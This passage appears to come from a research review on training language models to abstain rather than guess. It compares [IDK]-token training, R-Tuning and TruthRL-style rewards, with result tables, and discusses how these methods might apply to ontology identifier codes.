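| PopQA, [IDK] training | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |
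| TriviaQA, original | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0% |
| TriviaQA, confidence cut-off | 41.1% | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| TriviaQA, [IDK] training | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% |

On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell by more than half with no loss of right ones. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, more than nine in ten wrong answers disappeared, but so did 42% of the right ones. Identifiers resemble PopQA more than TriviaQA, since most of them are in the long tail.

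Cohen and colleagues also read 200 failures from each of three models and compared them with what the original model had answered.

| Failures after [IDK] training | Mistral 7B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as before | 68.5% | 59.5% | 52% |
| Different wrong answer | 6.5% | 12.5% | 22% |
| Wrong, but right before training | 9% | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| Abstained in words, such as "unknown" | 16% | 14.5% | 7.5% |

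Most of the errors that remained in the largest model after training were ones it had made before, while training the smallest model often replaced one wrong answer with another. Part of this difference comes from a technical failure in the 70-million- and 160-million-parameter models, which initially gave [IDK] a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero. This produced huge corrections and damaged the models' predictions in general.

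For identifiers, a single [IDK] token solves two problems with abstaining in words. The probability of abstention no longer splits between phrases such as "I don't know" and "I'm not sure". A model that has already written "HP:" could also still produce [IDK] instead of the digits, where switching to a sentence would be unnatural. The drawback is that the token can appear anywhere. When Cohen and colleagues had Mistral write summaries, they set the software to ignore [IDK] because it was likely to appear in a long text.

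### Fine-tuning on refusals and rewarding abstention

The simplest way to teach a chatbot to say that it does not know is to train it on examples of such answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning on the same models and questions.

The TruthRL paper's version of R-Tuning, which trains on examples, draws 256 answers to each training question, changes the label to "I don't know" if none is right, and then fine-tunes the model on all the questions. The paper's reinforcement learning methods draw a group of answers to each question, score them, and make the answers with above-average scores more likely. One method gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. TruthRL, the method the paper introduces, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

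The difference matters when the model doesn't have the answer. Suppose every response in a group is a wrong code except for one "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong scoring, they all get −1, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under TruthRL, the abstention scores above the group's average, so it becomes more likely. More generally, TruthRL makes abstention more likely when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, and less likely when it has fewer. This is the 50% threshold that comes with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

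The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, answered from memory.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% / 53.1% / 14.8% | 22.7% / 61.4% / 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% / 75.2% / 0% | 21.3% / 78.7% / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% / 33.5% / 46.6% | 9.8% / 11.3% / 78.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% / 63.3% / 0% | 28.6% / 70.6% / 0.8% |
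| TruthRL | 31.0% / 20.5% / 48.5% | 18.6% / 12.9% / 68.5% |

This experiment changes only the reward during training, as Naboulsi proposes for citations, but tests short factual questions. The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention and led to more right answers and more wrong ones, as the grading argument predicts. Fine-tuning on right answers, which involves no reward, also eliminated abstention, which fits Kang and colleagues' account. Guessing therefore has at least two sources in post-training, and correcting one may not remove the other.

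R-Tuning sharply reduced wrong answers, but it also eliminated more than a third of Llama's right answers and more than half of Qwen's. With TruthRL, Llama's share of right answers fell by only about one point. The comparison was less favourable to TruthRL on Qwen, where it left slightly more wrong answers than R-Tuning did. Qwen's share of right answers fell by four points, still far less than with R-Tuning.

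R-Tuning's test for missing knowledge would work badly for codes. If a model has a 2% chance of producing the right code on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right is more than 99%. The question then keeps the right code as its label, so fine-tuning teaches the model to attempt an answer that it nearly always gets wrong.

A fixed reward has problems too. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse" under the +1, 0, −1 scheme. It finds that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. These groups always favour abstention, so a model that is given many hard questions early in training is pushed strongly toward abstaining.

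Other researchers have therefore changed the reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on models that search for information, the basic reward for refusing is one minus the estimated chance of answering correctly. If that chance is 4%, refusing earns 0.96 and answering earns 0.04 on average. If it is 90%, refusing earns only 0.10. The method also penalizes the model for refusing more often in a batch of questions than these estimates justify. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead tests different fixed rewards for abstaining. Moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

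*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an abstention the same full point as a right answer, so a model could earn a perfect score by never answering. Qwen3-8B still kept most of its confident right answers, because training changed its behaviour as little as possible. It abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

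### From trivia to codes

The questions in SimpleQA, PopQA and the other sets used in these experiments are mainly about names, dates and places. Abstention could be easier to learn for arbitrary identifiers, because a model recalls so few of them that it would lose few correct answers by declining nearly all HPO questions. But identifiers are also harder in one respect, because a familiar term in the question can suppress a model's tendency to decline.

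Reinforcement learning also requires the model to abstain sometimes, so that there are abstentions to reward. If a prompt asks for the code alone and every sampled answer is a wrong code beginning with "HP", all the answers get the same score and TruthRL's reward reinforces none of them. Developers would first have to show the model some examples of declining, or phrase the questions in a way that encourages it.

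Prompts that request only a code probably make models abstain less, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-5-mini almost entirely stopped abstaining when the prompt told it to guess, which is a stronger instruction than one about format. GPT-3.5 produced fewer than half as many HPO codes from medical abstracts when it could leave the code blank, though GPT-4's output hardly changed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong birthdays when the prompt requested just a day and month, and only if the model knew them. Either the requested format outweighed the permission to abstain, or the model had no tendency to abstain anyway.

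Small models often fail to use an explicit option to abstain. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without an "I don't know" option. Adding the option lowered the average error rate only from 40.3% to 38.0%. On one set of 100 questions, Qwen3-4B changed two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different answer.

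Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used this instability by treating any change of answer as an abstention. The error rate fell to 20.1%, but the method also lost right answers to about 9% of the questions. Like the check on SimpleQA, it depends on guesses being unstable. It would work well on GPT-3.5's scattered guesses at rare Gene Ontology codes when the temperature is high, and badly on Pythia-12B's 30 Uberon strings.

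A direct test for codes would need only a few changes to Bombieri and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could give a chatbot the same labels under three prompts: one that requests only the code, one that adds "or reply UNKNOWN", and one that also states a penalty for wrong codes. If UNKNOWN mainly replaced the frequent wrong codes, frequency fallback would largely result from forcing the model to answer. If the model kept giving those codes but stopped giving rarer wrong ones, it would be treating its most common strings as known answers.
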